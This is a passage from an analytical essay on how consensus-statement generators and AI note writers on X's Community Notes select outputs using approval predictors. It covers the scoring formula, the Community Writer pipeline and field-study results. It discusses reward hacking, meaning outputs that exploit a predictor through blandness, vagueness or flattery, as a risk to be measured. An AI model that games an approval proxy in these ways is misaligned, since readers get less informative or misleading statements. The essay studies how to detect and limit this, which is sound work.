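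In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read outputs during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. The penalties still helped after the researchers had retrained the reward model on those habits, so retraining evidently hadn't fixed everything. Designers should therefore keep reading the top-scoring statements after each round of retraining.

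### Dividing a fixed number of ratings

Suppose the organizers of a consultation already have a predictor like the one from 2022 and can afford 100 new groups of five. Each group answers four questions in a session of up to an hour and rates six statements per question. At £15 per person, the average hourly rate in the 2022 study, the sessions cost £7,500. The organizers could divide the groups as follows.

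| Purpose | Groups | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the predictor | 50 | £3,750 | About 1,700 more training pairs |
| Choosing n | 10 | £750 | 240 rated statements |
| Final test against single samples | 40 | £3,000 | Can detect a difference of about 0.2 points |

The number of training pairs is an estimate based on about seven per participant, as in the 2022 study. That is 16% more than the 10,434 pairs the predictor already had.

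Using the same ratings from all 100 groups for both retraining and evaluation can make the system look better than it is. People's ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the statement, and a predictor can learn that variation too. Suppose six statements are equally good and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of five ratings then has a standard deviation of 0.67 points, and the highest of the six averages will be about 0.85 points above the mean by luck alone. A predictor that had memorized the ratings would pick that statement and appear to gain 0.85 points, but the gain would be zero with new raters.

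Wang and colleagues met the same problem when they used gold scores in training. They wrote that the gold reward was then "no longer a neutral evaluator", and had separate language models judge the results. Ratings used to choose n are also unsuitable for the final test, because the value that scores best on them will have done so partly by luck. Asghari and colleagues therefore kept separate prompts for training, for choosing settings and for the final evaluation. In a consultation, the ratings should be split by group and by question. If the same person's ratings appeared in both the training and test data, the predictor could do well by having learned that person's habits. After reporting the final test, the organizers can add its ratings to the training data for the next round, provided they recruit new people for the next test.

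Keeping 50 groups out of retraining costs little. Under the scaling law that Aouad and colleagues proposed, the extra pairs raise the achievable gain by 0.8% with 50 groups and by 1.5% with 100. (Ratings of top-scoring statements may be worth more than the law implies, since it doesn't distinguish between fresh and old data.)

Even with the 40 groups set aside, the final test can show whether selection still beats single samples, but probably not whether retraining helped. Selection as a whole added only 0.1 to 0.2 points in 2022, so a better predictor would probably add even less, and detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes about 160 groups. With this budget, the organizers could reasonably skip retraining, use a smaller n and spend the money on checking it.

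### Letting participants choose

The Habermas Machine has another safeguard, which works even if nobody retrains the predictor. Participants rank the four statements that won the simulated elections, criticize the winner and vote again on revisions. Tessler and colleagues used the Schulze method for both the real and simulated elections because it keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

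The ranking corrects errors that affect some, but not all, of the four statements. Suppose, in Gans's example, that each simulated election produces one winner and the group always picks the statement it likes best. In the last column, a random statement from the generator replaces one of the four winners.

| Candidates per election | Approval of a single winner | Chance that all four winners are exploits | Approval if people choose among four winners | Approval with three winners and one random statement |
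|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.6% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 57% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.74 |

The vote removes nearly all the damage with 16 candidates, but it changes nothing with 1,000 because all four statements are exploits. Human choice is therefore a good reason to trust a lightly optimized system, but it doesn't make heavy optimization safe.

The critiques add information that was missing from the original opinions. The predictor receives both, so its new predictions can account for objections that its earlier ones missed. Tessler and colleagues analysed the position each text took and found that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, the same as the minority's average share of the group, while the revised statements gave them a weight of 0.36.

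Participants still can't vote for a statement they never see. Suppose half of a generator's statements are specific and half are vague, and the predictor scores every vague one above every specific one. A specific statement can win a simulated election only if all 16 candidates are specific, which happens on average once in 65,536 elections. The group will almost always rank four vague statements. If someone's critique complains about the vagueness, the generator may produce specific revisions, but the same predictor selects which revisions the group sees. Voting also doesn't screen out flattery that participants enjoy.

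Reserving one of the four places for a randomly chosen statement would partly solve this. Half of the groups in this example would then see a specific statement, and the table suggests that the change does almost no harm when the predictor is working well. The idea is untested, and a random statement will sometimes be badly written. But every ranking would then compare the predictor's selections with a random statement, so organizers would learn from ordinary use whether people still prefer what the predictor selects.

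## Running under live ratings: AI writers on Community Notes

Users of the social network X already rate machine-written statements through a feature called Community Notes. Users propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, but only people can rate them.

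AI writers on Community Notes are the closest deployed systems to consensus statement generators. An AI writer has to produce one text that people with opposing views will approve of, and the largest of these writers uses models that predict approval to choose among its drafts. But a note adds facts to a post instead of stating a group's opinion, so it can be factually wrong in a way that "Councils should keep speed limits low around schools" can't. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, not whether they agree with it. X can also leave a post without a note if none wins enough support, whereas a consultation usually has to publish something.

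### How a note earns helpful status

Raters mark a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the core of the scoring model, which predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ by adding four terms:

$$\hat r_{un} = i_n + f_n\cdot f_u + i_u + \mu$$

$\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is large when the two are on the same side. $i_n$, the note's helpfulness score, captures what the other terms don't explain. The model estimates viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in past ratings, without data on anyone's politics.

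The software chooses all these values to minimize

$$\sum_{u,n}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + 0.15\Big(\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Big) + 0.03\Big(\sum_u \lVert f_u\rVert^2+\sum_n \lVert f_n\rVert^2\Big)$$

where the first sum covers every rating that someone has given. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint where it can. A note reaches helpful status if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and unhelpful status if it is −0.08 or lower. In between, it needs more ratings.

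Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 10 have a viewpoint of +1, $\mu$ is 0.2, and everyone is equally generous. All of the 90 and none of the 10 find note A helpful, while 80% of each group find note B helpful. A has the higher average rating, 0.9 to 0.8. But ignoring the penalties, the model fits A's ratings only with an $i_n$ of 0.3 and an $f_n$ of −0.5. B's ratings give an $i_n$ of 0.6 and an $f_n$ of zero, so only B reaches helpful status.

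This model handles two problems from the consensus systems. The term $i_u$ removes differences in generosity between raters, which the 2022 predictor left arbitrary, and a large majority can't push a note past the threshold by numbers alone. However, the penalties can make a good note miss the threshold if few people rate it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that the penalty on each note is fixed while the evidence about it grows with every rating, so the model pulls the scores of notes with few ratings more strongly toward zero.

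### Training a writer on predicted ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training AI writers on this score, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of users would rate a draft. The scoring formula would turn those predictions into an expected $i_n$, and training would make the writer more likely to produce notes for which it is high. Consensus statement generators have the same design but use a different rule to combine people's scores.

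The rule protects against some of the predictor's errors. Suppose half the simulated users have a viewpoint of −1 and half have +1. If the predictor overrates a draft by 0.2 for one side and underrates it by 0.2 for the other, the viewpoint term absorbs the error and $i_n$ doesn't change. If it overrates the draft by 0.2 for everyone, perhaps because the prose sounds authoritative, the whole error goes into $i_n$. Averaging over a larger group doesn't remove this shared error either.

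Li and colleagues warn that a writer trained only to maximize the predicted score would quickly find "a safe, bland optimum". They also worry that raters may not recognize inaccurate notes that are persuasive and seem neutral. To counter blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style, framing or research. They report no experiment, and a note can be unusual and still contain little information.

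They model the predictor on Supernotes, a 2024 system that four of them built. For each post, a language model combined the notes users had already proposed into many candidate notes. A scoring model trained on millions of past ratings predicted how a varied set of users would rate each candidate, and the system kept the one with the highest predicted helpfulness. In an offline experiment on 100 posts, recruited participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note about 75% of the time.

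That comparison doesn't show whether selection or good writing made the difference, because a language model that had read all the existing notes might have written a better note than any of them without any scoring. In a follow-up, participants also rated Supernotes more helpful than summaries written by a language model. This is better evidence that selection helped, though the summaries may have differed from the Supernote candidates in other ways.

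### The Community Writer

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Writer, the largest AI writer on the system. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so the people who run the platform also built and evaluated the writer. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, an account of building an independent writer, DiResta (2026) points out that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Miller and colleagues address this kind of concern by restricting the Community Writer to the public interface and subjecting its notes to the same quotas and scoring as everyone else's.

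It works as follows.

1. A model estimates whether each post that users have flagged is likely to end up with a helpful note. On the largest feed of posts, it discards about 83% of them.
2. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, research the post and write notes. One is the general model with a detailed prompt. The other, CN Grok, has had further training on data about which notes people found helpful. Either can decline to write.
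3. Each version writes up to three drafts, and a small model called ClaimOpinion picks the best of each set. Its developers trained it on past notes to predict raters' tags and the final status. It scores whether a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.
4. The Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained Grok, predicts whether the chosen draft will reach helpful status on that post. Further checks compare the draft with recent successes and failures and examine whether the sources support it.
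5. If drafts from both versions survive, the system submits CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts it may submit the general model's as well.
6. Once a note has three ratings, a Deletion Model checks it every 60 seconds, using counts of ratings and tags from each side of the viewpoint scale. It deletes notes that are unlikely to reach helpful status. With fewer than five ratings, it does so only when it is very confident.
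7. If the note still lacks helpful status after one hour or three hours, the system may write another that differs meaningfully from it.

ClaimOpinion and the Helpfulness Rejector predict the community's verdict, whereas an endorsement predictor scores one person at a time. Miller and colleagues do not say which algorithm they used to train CN Grok, so it is unclear how similar CN Grok is to the 2025 proposal.

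Choosing among three drafts is light optimization, at 0.43 nats by the best-of-n formula. Rejecting drafts can add much more. A filter that passes a share $q$ of drafts can move the output by up to $\log(1/q)$ nats. On the largest feed, where only 11.7% of posts with a draft receive a note, that limit is 2.1 nats. But some of that selection is between posts rather than wordings, and a consensus generator can't skip the questions on which agreement is hard.

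#### Results for June 2026

Between June 2 and June 29, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status. Its notes therefore reached that status about 1.6 times as often as everyone else's. They received only 22% of all ratings, partly because the Deletion Model withdraws weak notes before many people have rated them.

X sorts candidate posts into four main feeds, and the smallest contains the posts with the most demand for a note.

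| Feed | Posts with a draft | Share of these that received a note | Share of those that reached helpful status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,938 | 28.4% | 10.5% |
| Large | 41,922 | 29.8% | 7.9% |
| XL | 69,857 | 20.2% | 9.6% |
| XXL | 76,787 | 11.7% | 10.5% |

About nine in ten posts with a submitted note never got one that was rated helpful, although every note had passed a model meant to reject likely failures. Most of these failures could have causes other than prediction error, so the figure doesn't show that the model was wrong 90% of the time.

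A note effectively needs about 10 ratings to reach helpful status, and 54% of all undecided notes on X have fewer. If the same share of the Community Writer's unsuccessful notes had too few ratings, its success rate among notes with enough ratings would be about 18%, twice the overall figure. The Deletion Model also removes some notes after a handful of ratings, and a few of those might have recovered. Little can be learned from the similar success rates across feeds, because the designers set stricter thresholds on the larger feeds to keep the rates up.

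A success rate doesn't measure a predictor's error. A predictor that gives a note a 10% chance is exactly right if one such note in ten succeeds. Measuring its error requires comparing predicted probabilities with outcomes, but Miller and colleagues publish accuracy curves only for the model that picks posts and the one that deletes notes. They publish none for ClaimOpinion or the Helpfulness Rejector, the two models that judge a draft's content before anyone has rated it. No one can know how many rejected drafts people would have liked, because nobody saw them.

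#### Revising notes after people rate them

X also uses live ratings to improve notes, much as the Habermas Machine uses critiques. In its Collaborative Notes feature, launched in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, and raters can suggest changes that Grok may include in the next version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts. Notes generally became more helpful with successive revisions, though not with every one. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim helped most, and a predictor scoring the original draft would not have had them.

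Even so, collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone. De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as a major reason. Collaborative notes also mostly appear on posts that attract no other notes, so the comparison partly reflects differences between the posts. The analysis of which suggestions helped covers only the 285 revisions that used a suggestion and had helpfulness scores for both versions.

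### A field study of another writer

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Grok gathered evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and, if so, wrote it. The prompt asked for notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful. They did not train the writer on ratings. They used the pipeline's only prediction of approval, ClaimOpinion, as a quality check, not to choose among drafts.

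Li and Bakker grouped raters by the viewpoint that X's model had inferred, which closely tracks politics.

| Raters | "Helpful" ratings, AI notes | "Helpful" ratings, human notes | "Not helpful" ratings, AI notes | "Not helpful" ratings, human notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

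(These are averages over notes, so a note with five ratings counts as much as one with five hundred.)

A mixed-effects model of the individual ratings gives the AI notes' advantage, on the scale from 0 to 1, as

$$0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

for a rater with viewpoint $f$, where positive values are to the right. The advantage peaks slightly left of centre and falls to zero at about 0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left. Beyond those points, the fitted curve favours human notes. The exact crossing points depend on the assumption of a quadratic curve, but a version with three groups of raters agrees about the right. There the advantage is about 0.10 for neutral and left-leaning raters and only 0.01 for right-leaning ones.

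The advantage is also much smaller when the same person rates both kinds of note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of these pairs, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

#### Fewer failures and fewer successes

Only 1.1% of the AI notes reached unhelpful status, compared with 4.1% of the human notes. But fewer also reached helpful status, 13.1% compared with 18.0%. One would expect this pattern from bland notes that few readers object to or find convincing.

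Differences in exposure could produce part of the same pattern. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, while people can write whenever they like. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51. The scoring model holds back notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker checked this in several ways.

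| Comparison | Helpful status, AI | Helpful status, human | Unhelpful status, AI | Unhelpful status, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% | 2.1% | 6.1% |

The AI writers' shortfall in helpful notes nearly disappears when exposure is similar, so exposure probably explains most of it. They still have fewer unhelpful notes. When the researchers recomputed the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, by 0.019. The threshold for helpful status is 0.40.

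None of these checks is perfect. Requiring a minimum number of ratings could select different kinds of AI and human notes, and the comparison within an hour covers only 405 notes. But in that comparison the AI notes received a median of 54 ratings, against 57 for the human notes, so raters did not simply ignore them.

### Inoffensive or better?

After correction for exposure, the AI notes succeed about as often as human notes and fail less often. Some evidence suggests that they do this by avoiding offence. The advantage is largest among moderates. Raters who criticized a note were less likely to call it argumentative or biased if an AI had written it (15.4% against 22.3%), and they complained less often of opinion or speculation. But they more often said that the post hadn't needed a note (36.6% against 25.7%). Li and Bakker found that the AI writer sometimes mistook jokes and opinions for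 factual claims.

X's quota for AI writers also rewards caution. It depends on a "hit rate", the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all notes. A writer can publish 50 notes a day with a hit rate of 10%, and 500 with a hit rate of 20%. A writer whose notes are rated helpful 10% of the time and never rated unhelpful gets the same quota as one whose notes are rated helpful 14% of the time and unhelpful 4% of the time. A developer could therefore end up favouring inoffensive notes even without training on predicted ratings.

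Other results suggest that the AI notes were better. Raters praised their sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%), and the sources were somewhat more reliable according to independent ratings of news outlets. Tone, at least as measured by software, explains little of the advantage. When Li and Bakker controlled for toxicity, sentiment, length, reading difficulty and the number of links, the AI coefficient fell only from 0.104 to 0.088. Critical raters were no more likely to fault AI notes than human notes for missing key points, the complaint one would expect about vague writing.

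The evidence therefore points more toward neutral, better-sourced notes than toward empty ones. A neutral tone is arguably part of a good fact-check. However, raters did not find the AI notes more accurate. They marked 24.0% of them incorrect, compared with 22.6% of the human notes, a difference that chance could easily explain. These percentages, like those for the other complaints, count only ratings of "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The AI label may also have raised or lowered ratings.

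For consensus statements, the study is reassuring about AI writing in general but not about overoptimization, because its writer was barely optimized against a predictor. The Community Writer uses far more prediction, but nobody has published a comparable analysis of its wording. Neutral language may also be a bigger problem in a consensus statement than in a note, because the opinions that a neutral writer leaves out are the statement's subject matter.

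### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of predictor selection, researchers would need to run the same writer with and without it and have the same people rate both sets of notes. None of the published comparisons does this. Miller and colleagues compare the Community Writer with writers that use different models and choose different posts. Li and Bakker compare one AI writer with people. The random 10% of posts on which the Community Writer may submit two notes comes close, but both notes have passed the same selection. Miller and colleagues also do not report a comparison that would show the effect of CN Grok's special training.

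The experiment would be easy to add. CN Grok would write three drafts for a post, and the system would submit both ClaimOpinion's choice and a randomly chosen draft, skipping posts where the two are the same. Raters would see them in random order, and the Deletion Model would stay off until enough people had rated both. Repeating this with 16 and 64 drafts would show whether approval keeps rising with the number of drafts. Outside readers could check accuracy and count specific claims, in case raters come to prefer less informative notes.

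Li and Bakker's data allow a rough estimate of how large the experiment would need to be. They had 21,978 cases in which one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, and their test for a preference between the two kinds gave a $z$ of 5.1. An 80% chance of detecting an equally large effect requires a $z$ of about 2.8, or roughly 6,600 such cases. Each pair of notes in their study had about 18 raters in common, so around 360 posts might be enough. Differences between pairs of notes would raise that number, as would a smaller effect, which is possible with selection among three drafts. But the Community Writer submitted notes on more than 37,000 posts in four weeks, so even an experiment ten times as large would need about a tenth of them.

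Unfiltered drafts can do harm before anyone rejects them. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that has since disappeared. The experiment should therefore keep the source checks for every draft and randomize only whether drafts are selected by predicted helpfulness.
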